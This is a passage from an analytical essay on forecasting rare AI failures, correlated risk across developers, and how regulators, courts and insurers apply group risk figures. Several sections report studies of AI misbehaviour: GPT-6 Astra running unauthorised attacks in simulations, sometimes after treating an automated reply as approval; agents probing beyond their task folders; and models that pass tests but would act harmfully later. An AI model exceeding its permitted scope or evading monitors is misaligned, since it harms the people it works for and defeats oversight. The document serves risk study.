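In the second case, the independence formula overstates the chance of any failure but understates how many there would be if any occurred. Under both beliefs, the average is ten failures in a billion interactions. Under the first, the number would probably be between four and sixteen. Under the second, it would be either none or about a thousand, which could all happen on the same day if someone published a prompt that triggered the flaw. Copies can fail from a common cause, as companies can in the earlier problem.

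Passing ten thousand tests would barely help to choose between the two beliefs, since even a flawed model would pass them all 99% of the time.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that a developer may test a model on only thousands of examples before release, even though customers may then send it billions of queries a day.

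In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query produces a harmful output on any one attempt. They run the query many times or, with less computation, calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text. This lets them distinguish a query that works once in 10,000 attempts from one that works once in a billion, though both would look safe if run only once.

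If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and each runs once, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from the few most dangerous queries, and a small test may include none as dangerous as those that turn up later. But Jones and colleagues found that the extremes grow in a regular way, with −ln(*p*) for the most dangerous query shrinking by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold.

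For example, suppose the most dangerous query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 0.0045%, so −ln(*p*) is 10, and the most dangerous in a thousand has a probability of 0.034%, so −ln(*p*) is 8. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln(*p*) by 0.8. The forecast is 6.4 for the most dangerous query in 10,000, a probability of 0.17%, and about 5.1 for the most dangerous in 100,000, a probability of 0.6%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest values in the test set.

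They tried it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Anthropic models. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value, compared with 72% across all their settings for this task. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must have been off by a factor of thousands. The average absolute error was under two percentage points, so those large ratios mostly involve tiny probabilities.

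The method was better than a simpler one that fits a curve to all the test queries instead of the highest ten. It underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. With 1,000 test queries, its estimates of the chance of at least one harmful output were off by an average factor of 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

Another experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closer to comparing deployments. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a use such as sales or medicine. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its own weights elsewhere. They used a small sample of system prompts to forecast the highest probability of such an answer under any prompt in a larger set. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average,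 but by 14 points on questions where no sampled prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The model may also act differently with real tools than it does on artificial questions.

All of this assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could sample past usage or run a small public trial. That may work for ordinary customers, but attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and a new product can attract users unlike any in the trial. The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were a thousand times the size of the test set, so they did not check the extrapolation from thousands of tests to billions of real queries.

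### Estimating failures that no test has found

Jones and colleagues still need test queries with measurable elicitation probabilities. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate the chance of a catastrophic output without finding any input that causes one. The researchers write the quantity as

P(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1), for inputs *x* drawn from a distribution *D*

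Here *M*(*x*) is the model's output, and *C* is a detector that returns 1 if the output would be catastrophic. The idea is to look inside the model for the conditions that would have to coincide to produce such an output. In the centre's example, an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active together, and each is active for one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

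The probability in that example depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the same inputs activated all 20 features, it would be 1 in 100. The researchers know about this problem and give their own example, in which two layers of a network compute the same complicated yes-or-no value and a final step checks whether the two values agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time can fail to capture the connection, treat the values as separate coin tosses, and put the chance of agreement at 50%.

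The approach is still a research proposal. The centre reports that its methods had not yet outperformed versions of importance sampling, a standard technique that oversamples risky inputs and then corrects for this. The centre also lacks a detector good enough for real catastrophes. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system check the stronger one's outputs, but the weaker system might miss some dangerous ones.

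An estimate of this kind applies only to the distribution *D* that the analyst chose. The analyst can widen *D* by adding random noise to ordinary inputs, or use the whole range of inputs that a team of hostile testers might produce, but neither is sure to include the situation that matters. The centre's hardest case is a model that behaves well in tests but would act harmfully on one future input that the testers can't construct. The estimate for such a model could be very low and correct for *D* even though the model is dangerous.

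Testing can also miss rare failures even when test inputs look exactly like real ones, because a model usually runs far longer in use than in training. If a model acted harmfully once in ten million interactions on average, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no harmful actions in a million tests, but a billion interactions after release would produce about a hundred.

### Converting a benchmark score

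Most safety benchmarks are simpler. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the share of tests that a model passed or failed. They argue that this share is not a probability of harm in use, partly because benchmarks ignore how often people make each kind of request. They propose the correction

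calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common the request is in real use

The paper applies this method to Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm, and such requests made up 0.05% of queries in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Together, these figures give about 1 unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries. Hateful content had a refusal rate of 95.1% and a share of 0.14%, which gives about 1 in 15,000.

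Two of the four results that Yu and colleagues publish don't follow from their own inputs. For violence and extremism they give 1.15%, but such requests were only 0.79% of all queries, and a model can't answer more requests than it receives. The formula gives 0.15%. For sexual content they give 0.12%, but the formula gives 0.90%. The two published values may have been swapped, though even then they match the formula's results only roughly. The correction is sensible, and the recalculated frequencies strengthen the case for it because they differ by a factor of six even though the refusal rates for violence and sexual content are similar, at 80.6% and 84.8%.

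To use the result for a particular deployment, an analyst has to assume that its users ask for the same things as often as WildChat's users do, and phrase them like the benchmark's questions. The first assumption would be false for a crisis helpline. If 5% of its queries were about self-harm instead of 0.05%, the same model would answer about 1,100 such requests per million queries instead of 11. The second would be false if attackers rephrased refused requests. The calibrated frequency also measures exposure to possible harm rather than injuries, since the answer to an unrefused request may be harmless or useless.

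### Two models from one developer

A developer's average can hide large differences between its models. In simulations AISI published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for its earlier GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The simulations involved no live systems, and AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity.

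The gap is probably not due to chance. The percentages would fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48, for example, and two equally risky models would show a gap that large less than 1% of the time. An analyst who averaged the two models would get about 18%, which matches neither model's rate. Customers who moved from Sol to Astra would raise that average even if OpenAI changed nothing about how it operates.

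These percentages all come from simulations, not real deployments. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, but Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs that the environment was artificial. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval. The rate might be much lower in a deployment where a person refused such requests, though Astra occasionally completed an attack even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit it to listed local systems.

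OpenAI ranks the two models the other way round. In its alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both rankings could be correct, because the two sets of tests used different tasks, and Astra could behave better than Sol on most work but worse on security tests. In a later clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI accepts that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A customer would do best to use the evidence from tasks most like their own.

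The models also differ in ability. AISI's simulated company network had no deliberately planted attack route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while Sol never succeeded. Eleven successes in 11 finished runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6 Astra's success rate under these conditions is at least about 76%. The conditions favored the models because a setup error let them start further inside the network than AISI intended and no security team was watching. Even so, years of safe use of Sol would be weak evidence about Astra if the danger depended on an ability that Sol lacked.

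### Agents that share a model

Two deployments of the same model can still turn out differently. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, studied this by following AI agents the way medical researchers follow groups of patients. Their unit is the individual agent, and they treat the underlying model as its genetic makeup, which many agents can share. They measure an agent's age in completed tasks because some models work faster than others.

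Jiang and Colditz's first study followed 200 agents, built on nine models from five developers, through the same 18 data-analysis tasks. They recorded "curiosity", when an agent opened a file in its task folder that the task didn't need, and "probing", when it went beyond the folder, for example by searching the system or trying something the environment blocked. Agents probed in 641 of the 3,600 attempts, or 18%.

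That 18% is an average across agents whose risks differed. If every agent had independently had an 18% chance of probing in each task, only about six of the 200 would have completed all 18 tasks without probing. In fact 128 did, and the other 72 probed in about half of their tasks. Differences between the nine models probably explain some of this clustering.

An agent that had been curious earlier in a task had about twice the odds of probing later in it (1.96, 95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). Jiang and Colditz adjusted this figure for the underlying model, the task and how far into the task the agent was. Without the adjustment for the model, a single model prone to both behaviours could have created the association. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of the probing (interval 5% to 38%). Curiosity became less common as the agents completed more tasks,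 but probing did not.

The second study gave 20 tasks to each of 106 agents built on the same nine models, and 30% of the answers were wrong or missing. When two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs, so one customer's good result doesn't guarantee the next customer's. For two answers picked at random from the whole study, the figure would be about 42%. Results for the same model and task were therefore much more alike than results in general, partly because some tasks were harder for all the agents.

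Jiang and Colditz caution that their results do not show how deployed agents behave. The agents worked in a standard test environment, and 20 tasks is a short history compared with months of use. Probing included minor acts such as listing the contents of another folder, so the 18% is not a rate of serious incidents. An unmeasured factor might also cause both curiosity and probing. They chose models partly by market share and did not rank them, so their averages combine several developers and can't provide a figure for any one of them.

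### After the first failed attempt

The risk from a deployment also depends on what the developer does when something goes wrong. AISI calls a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context a "safety case". A safety case that considers only the chance that a single harmful attempt succeeds omits whether there will be a second attempt.

Suppose a flawed model keeps making attempts to cause serious harm. Each has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 90% chance of failing and being noticed, and a 9% chance of failing unnoticed. If the developer ignores the failures, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If it withdraws every copy the first time it notices an attempt, the model causes harm only if it succeeds before that happens. The chance is

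0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90) = 1.1%

This limit holds however many attempts the model would otherwise have made. Shared weights spread a flaw to every deployment, but they also let the developer treat one noticed failure as a warning about all deployments and act on them all at once. It can't do this for open models, because it can't recall copies that users have already downloaded.

The 1.1% figure is based on an immediate response. If agents made 20 further attempts in the week before the developer stopped them, the chance of at least one success from those 20 alone would be 18%. OpenAI's delay in the Hugging Face case was at least a week. Many copies acting at once would have the same effect as a slow response, because the other attempts would begin before anyone could react to the first.

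A repair can also make the remaining attempts harder to notice. If the developer retrained the model after the first failure, and the only effect was that the developer noticed 50% of attempts instead of 90%, the chance of harm before the next warning would rise from 1.1% to 2.0% (0.01 / 0.51). The developer would see fewer failures and might conclude that the retraining had worked. It needs to check whether the model is making fewer attempts or the monitor is missing more of them before it applies the updating formula to the new record.

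Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could assess a deployment's risk before a failure occurs by tracking the highest elicitation probability among the queries the model receives. Developers would then use the paper's method to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Because the queries come from real use, this would reduce the mismatch between tests and deployment, although an attacker could still send a query unlike any the model had received.

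## How should regulators, courts and insurers use a group figure?

Regulators, courts and insurers all apply group figures to single companies, but they don't all have to assume that the companies are alike in the same ways. An insurer who charges every developer the same premium assumes that they have similar expected losses. A court that divides damages by market share assumes that every unit sold was equally dangerous. A company that relaxes its safeguards to match a rival's assumes that its model adds no danger beyond what the rival's model already creates. A regulator who divides a total limit equally among developers needs none of these assumptions, but may set the individual limits much too low.

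### Dividing a risk budget

A risk tolerance is the highest probability of a given harm that a regulator will accept. If it covers a whole industry, the regulator can divide it among the developers. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that any developer's AI causes a catastrophe. An equal split would allow five developers 1 in 50,000 each, or twenty developers 1 in 200,000 each.

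The chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the developers' individual chances. So if every developer stays within its share of the industry's budget, the industry stays within the budget, whether or not the developers' failures are correlated. Giving each developer the industry's whole budget of 1 in 10,000 would be a serious mistake, because the total chance could then reach 1 in 2,000 with five developers and 1 in 500 with twenty.

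Splitting the industry's risk budget equally among developers is too strict when they tend to fail together. The table shows the highest risk each developer could have without the industry exceeding that budget.

| How the developers' failures are related | Five developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| They are independent | Almost exactly 1 in 50,000 | Almost exactly 1 in 200,000 |
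| A shared method may be unsafe, and each developer then fails half the time | 1 in 19,400 | 1 in 20,000 |
| One common cause makes all of them fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last row, twenty developers are no more dangerous than one, so an equal split would be twenty times stricter than necessary.

A regulator could budget separately for flaws that all five developers share. It might reserve half of the 1 in 10,000 for those flaws and divide the other half among the developers, giving each 1 in 100,000 for failures of its own. A developer's total risk could then be as high as 1 in 16,700, three times what the equal split allows, and the industry would still be within its budget. But the regulator would have to know how much of the risk is shared. If it doesn't, the equal split is the safer choice, though it would forbid some activity that the budget could have allowed.

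An equal split also ignores company size. A company could double its allowance by dividing in two, and each new entrant would reduce everyone else's. Allowances based on hours of AI activity would avoid both problems but give the largest developers most of the budget. Under either system, the absence of catastrophes could not show that developers were complying, because by the rule of three, ruling out a rate above 1 in 50,000 a year takes about 150,000 developer-years without a catastrophe. The regulator would have to rely on tests and risk models.

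### One threshold for every company

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed common minimum thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They start with their expected-harm formula and adjust the result for how a company releases its model:

harm under a release condition = exposure factor × harm with public access

The exposure factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's servers. It is lower when only vetted customers can, and may be higher when people can download the model and remove its safeguards.

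For cyberattacks, they estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. They compare this with the $1 billion property-damage threshold in California's SB 53, and calculate that the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to get below that threshold. They don't claim that any existing access scheme cuts exposure that far.

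The comparison is loose, as Anterola and colleagues accept, because the act's threshold applies to a single incident and their estimate is an annual total. About 73% of that total comes from phishing and other low-skill crime, mostly in small amounts. The estimate also leaves out AI's value to defenders. If defenders cancelled out all the low-skill crime, about $18 billion would remain, though that still depends on the paper's illustrative inputs.

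A model would trigger the proposed extra safeguards by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget, regardless of these dollar figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so both would have triggered the safeguards in April 2026. Only OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold that led it to act. A regulator could use this test to measure each company's model directly, without assuming that the two were alike.

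Anterola and colleagues' rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. The rule could also miss a dangerous model by chance. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time.

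Regulators also can't use these expected-harm figures to work out how much of an industry budget each company is using, because Anterola and colleagues compare each model with a world without AI. If the same criminals could use either of two models to do the same $10 billion of damage, each model's figure would be $10 billion, but the total damage would also be $10 billion. If two models served different criminals and each added $0.9 billion, both would stay below the $1 billion reference but together add $1.8 billion.

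Anterola and colleagues give no expected-harm figure for biological weapons because all three parts of the formula lack data. There have been effectively no sophisticated attacks in modern times from which to estimate a yearly number, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but unlike estimates for cybercrime, theirs can't be checked against past attacks.

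Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If half of attackers could already plan an attack themselves, even perfect help with planning would only double that chance. The main obstacles are obtaining materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it, which require physical resources and practical skill. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole process, remains difficult for current models and has been validated across companies. They therefore describe what a future threshold should measure, mainly how much AI helps at those harder stages.

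One test for AI that speeds up AI research compares a company with its own past. A model would reach the threshold if the company's progress was at least five times its earlier rate for at least three months. The calculated rate for Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times Anthropic's earlier rate. This test avoids the need for comparable developers, but a rise in the rate could also come from extra computing power or staff.

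### The EU's test for similar models

The European Union has a more formal test of whether one model's safety evidence can stand in for another's. It is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the safety chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a developer first needs a "safe reference model". A model can have that status for a particular risk if:

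- it was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report;
- the developer relying on it knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards;
- there are no other reasonable grounds for thinking its risk unacceptable.

The developer then compares its new model with the reference model. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" only if it meets three conditions. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. Second, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher, apart from negligible differences. Third, the developer must know of no difference in design or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk. If the new model meets these conditions, the developer doesn't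 have to publish a summary of its safety report. It may also avoid an independent external evaluation, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

This is close to conditional interchangeability, except that the new model may also be safer than the old one. The developer has to compare the two models separately for each risk. If a new model had improved only in its persuasive abilities, it might qualify on cyberattack risk but not on manipulation risk.

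The test mainly helps developers compare their own models. Under the code, a developer is presumed to know enough about a model if it built the model or has all the information needed to assess it fully, including its parameters. A rival's closed model would rarely qualify. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of one model together and can demonstrate the safety of the largest.

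A weakness of the first condition is that a model released before the chapter was published can qualify without a full assessment. Comparing benchmark scores could also miss differences in exposure, even though the code lists the number of users and access to tools among the sources of risk.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Several companies' policies allow a comparison that requires much less knowledge of the other model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of the references are vague, but Anthropic and OpenAI described when they might lower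 their safeguards.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed this if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. It replaced the policy in February 2026.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets more conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released or developed a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

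There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a terrorist can easily get the same help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's may inconvenience legitimate customers without preventing an attack. Safeguards also take time and money, so a careful company could lose business to less careful competitors without making anyone safer.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can tell when this is true. A company has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how good its safeguards are, and how relaxing its own safeguards would affect the total risk. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold requiring them. A rival may also keep some safeguards secret, so its model can look less protected than it is.

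For deliberate misuse, the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths may be more useful together. An attacker might also choose a famous model because they have never heard of a more dangerous one.

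The number of accidents depends more directly on how many people use each model. Suppose Alder's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations and its rival's does so once in 100,000. If Alder has a billion conversations a year and relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, its dangerous answers rise from 1,000 to 10,000 a year. The additional 9,000 go to Alder's users, who did not face the rival's higher rate before.

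Williams and colleagues suggest that two models, each with a 1% risk of loss of control, could together carry double the risk of one. That is nearly right if the models fail independently, but the total would be lower if they shared a cause of failure. They add that escaped models might exchange code or strategies, so two failures could do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone.

OpenAI's promise to remain safer than its competitor does not by itself prevent a large increase in total risk. Suppose Alder has a 2% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe and its rival has an independent 10% risk, so the total is 11.8%. Alder could let its own risk rise to 9% and still be safer than the rival, but the total would rise to 18.1%. The total would be 10% only if every failure at Alder coincided with one at the rival. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is therefore the important one, but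 also the hardest to check.

### Choosing a baseline that doesn't move

The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list baselines such as human performance without the model, the models available in a past year such as 2023, the company's previous model, and a competitor's current model. A new model might make an attack ten times more likely than in 2023 but hardly more likely than last month.

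If the baseline moves with each release, small increases can accumulate. Suppose a rule allows each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the latest model on the market. After twenty releases, the risk could reach 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times its original level without any company breaking the rule. If the baseline had stayed fixed at the original model, the rule would have limited the total increase to 10%. Williams and colleagues call this gradual increase a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also warn of a sudden version, in which one careless company relaxes its safeguards and the others quickly follow.

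Companies in other industries rarely use a competitor's poor record as an excuse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower standards because a rival had more fatal crashes. One principle in European transport regulation is that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline also moves, but it becomes stricter as the industry gets safer.

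A fixed baseline still doesn't limit total risk. If fifty developers each stayed within 10% of the original model's risk, there would be fifty risky models in use instead of one. A regulator therefore needs a separate estimate of the total, and companies that assess only their own additions don't have to produce one.

### Dividing damages by market share

A company that relaxes a safeguard because a competitor did may still be liable in court. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill even if it had taken precautions. Some courts would still hold all five operators liable, because otherwise each would escape liability by pointing to the others. A company that relaxed a safeguard would also struggle to argue that a danger it had once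 guarded against was unforeseeable.

A court may also be unable to tell whose product caused the harm. In an ordinary civil case, the victim must show that a particular company was more likely than not responsible. If five companies sold equal amounts of the same pill and nobody knows whose pill the victim took, each company is only 20% likely to have supplied it. The victim would lose against all five, even though one of them must have supplied the pill.

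This happened with DES (diethylstilbestrol), a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that injured some of their daughters. Hundreds of companies made it, and every unit was chemically identical, as Page explains in *Write This Down*. By the time the daughters fell ill, most couldn't find out which company had supplied their mothers.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a victim sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the drug DES sold. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills the victim's mother took. A company with 30% of sales would pay $3 million of a $10 million award. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court used national market shares and held companies liable even if they proved that they had not supplied the victim's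 mother.

Market share works here as a group frequency. If every pill is equally dangerous, a company with 30% of sales will cause about 30% of the injuries in the long run. It pays roughly the right total over many cases, even though it pays for some injuries it didn't cause and pays less than the full cost of those it did. The companies can differ, as long as their pills are interchangeable.

### Are AI models alike enough?

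Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their systems use similar methods, and some injuries, such as those from AI-assisted gene editing, may appear only years later. She also sees a moral reason to share responsibility among companies that learn from one another's products and follow the same safety standards. But she acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to extend the doctrine beyond cases involving the drug DES.

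Similar methods are probably not enough. According to doc.surf's *Market share liability*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused in *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997) to treat lead paints as interchangeable because they contained different pigments and amounts of lead and could differ in toxicity. The Gray Swan tests described earlier show that frontier models differ at least as clearly.

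Market share can be a very poor guide for dividing damages when products differ in danger. Suppose Alder's model accounts for 80% of the use of some kind of AI and Birch's for 20%, but Birch's causes ten times as much harm per use. Birch would cause about 71% of the harm but pay for only 20% of it. A court could instead divide damages according to the risk each company created, but it would need a reliable risk figure for each company.

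The closest match to DES would be several companies running unmodified copies of the same downloadable model, because a victim might not know which company's copy had caused the harm. The companies might still use different filters or give the model different tools. The court would also have to decide whether to measure market share by users, queries or hours of activity.

Lior thinks that market-share liability would encourage companies to keep track of the AI products they release. It would under *Sindell*, where a company can avoid liability if its records prove that its model wasn't involved. Under *Hymowitz*, a company with that proof would still have to pay, so it would have less reason to keep the records.

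Group evidence is more useful for showing that a danger was foreseeable. Lior notes that experts often warn about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, although nobody can predict each specific failure. She argues that courts should ask whether a company could foresee the general type of harm. An industry-wide risk survey would be relevant to that question, but it wouldn't show that one company's model caused a particular injury.

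Other proposals focus on the individual company. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (July 2026) would classify frontier models as products under state product liability law and their developers, in most cases, as manufacturers. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, negligence law, under which a court asks whether a company took reasonable care. Industry practice is relevant to that question but doesn't settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios to receive storm warnings, even though radios were not yet standard on tugs.

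### Class rates and individual rates

Insurers can use a group figure without knowing who caused a particular loss, because they only need the average to be right. With a class rate, an insurer charges every customer in a group the same amount per unit of exposure, such as a year of operation. An individual rate adjusts that amount for the customer's own safeguards and record, using a credibility weight like the one described earlier.

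A class rate can fail because of adverse selection if customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. In the earlier monitoring example, three of ten developers have a 24% risk of failure and seven have a 4% risk, for an average of 10%. If each failure costs $10 million, the insurer needs an average premium of $1 million before expenses. The seven safer developers expect losses of only $400,000 each and may decide not to buy. If they don't, the remaining three expect losses of $2.4 million each, and their premiums would cover less than half of what the insurer expects to pay.

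Individual rates reduce the problem and reward companies for better safeguards. Since a clean record is weak evidence about catastrophes, the insurer would have to inspect safeguards and judge how much each one lowers the risk.

### Why correlated losses defeat pooling

An accurate average isn't enough if the insurer runs out of money in a bad year. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, applies insurance mathematics to software subscriptions and sets two conditions, which apply equally to ordinary insurance:

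total premiums ≥ (1 + η) × expected total loss

P(total loss > total premiums + reserve) ≤ α

Here η is a safety margin and α is the chance of a shortfall that the insurer will accept. If customers' losses are independent, their total becomes more predictable relative to its average as the number of customers grows, so the insurer needs a smaller reserve per customer.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies that each have a 10% risk of failure, and it accepts a 1% chance of running out of money. If the failures are independent, it must be able to pay for 18 failures. In the earlier shared-method example, it must be able to pay for 58, although the expected number is ten in both cases.

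Adding customers barely helps an insurer when they all share a method. With 1,000 independent companies, the insurer needs enough money to cover the failure of about 12% of them, down from 18% with fewer companies. When the companies share a method, the proportion falls only from 58% to 53%. An insurer that covers thousands of businesses using AI could have the same problem if most of them rely on models from three developers.

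Insurers can refuse the risk or limit what they pay on each policy, but a limit leaves the remaining losses to victims or the state. Lior reported in 2024 that more insurers, including Munich Re and Vouch, were offering cover for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has since prepared optional clauses, for use from January 2026, that exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer can therefore cover AI in a specialist policy, where it can inspect the system and set a limit, and exclude AI from policies whose prices don't account for it.

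### Pricing catastrophes that have never happened

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate losses when there are no past claims. One team writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters then independently estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the teams repeat the process with new and improved scenarios.

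Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has yet thought of. An analyst who uses only past losses gives the last two groups no weight. Writing scenarios helps with missing probabilities, and it also moves events out of the unimagined group, where nobody can estimate their probability.

Terrorism insurance is a precedent. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The description gave the amount of explosive, the radioactive material in the car, and the wind's speed and direction, so an insurer could work out which insured buildings and workers would be in the affected area.

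That exercise supports only half of the proposal, because the quoted instructions were to estimate what the attack would cost, not how likely it was. For AI catastrophes, the underwriters would also have to judge the probability, with no past cases to check it against. Detailed stories can mislead them, because each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written but may make it seem more believable. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent, which should help, but the underwriters still have to read the stories and could be misled by the detail.

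An underwriter who uses such a scenario to set one developer's premium has to know which developers it could involve. Suppose underwriters estimate a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an attack on power networks that causes $100 billion in losses. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If only Alder's model could carry out the attack, Alder's premium should include all $50 million. If five developers' models were equally likely to be responsible, each developer's premium should include $10 million.

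The insurer would then collect the right amount on average, but paying for one attack would take 2,000 years of those premiums. In terrorism insurance, the US government deals with this problem by agreeing to pay part of the largest losses.
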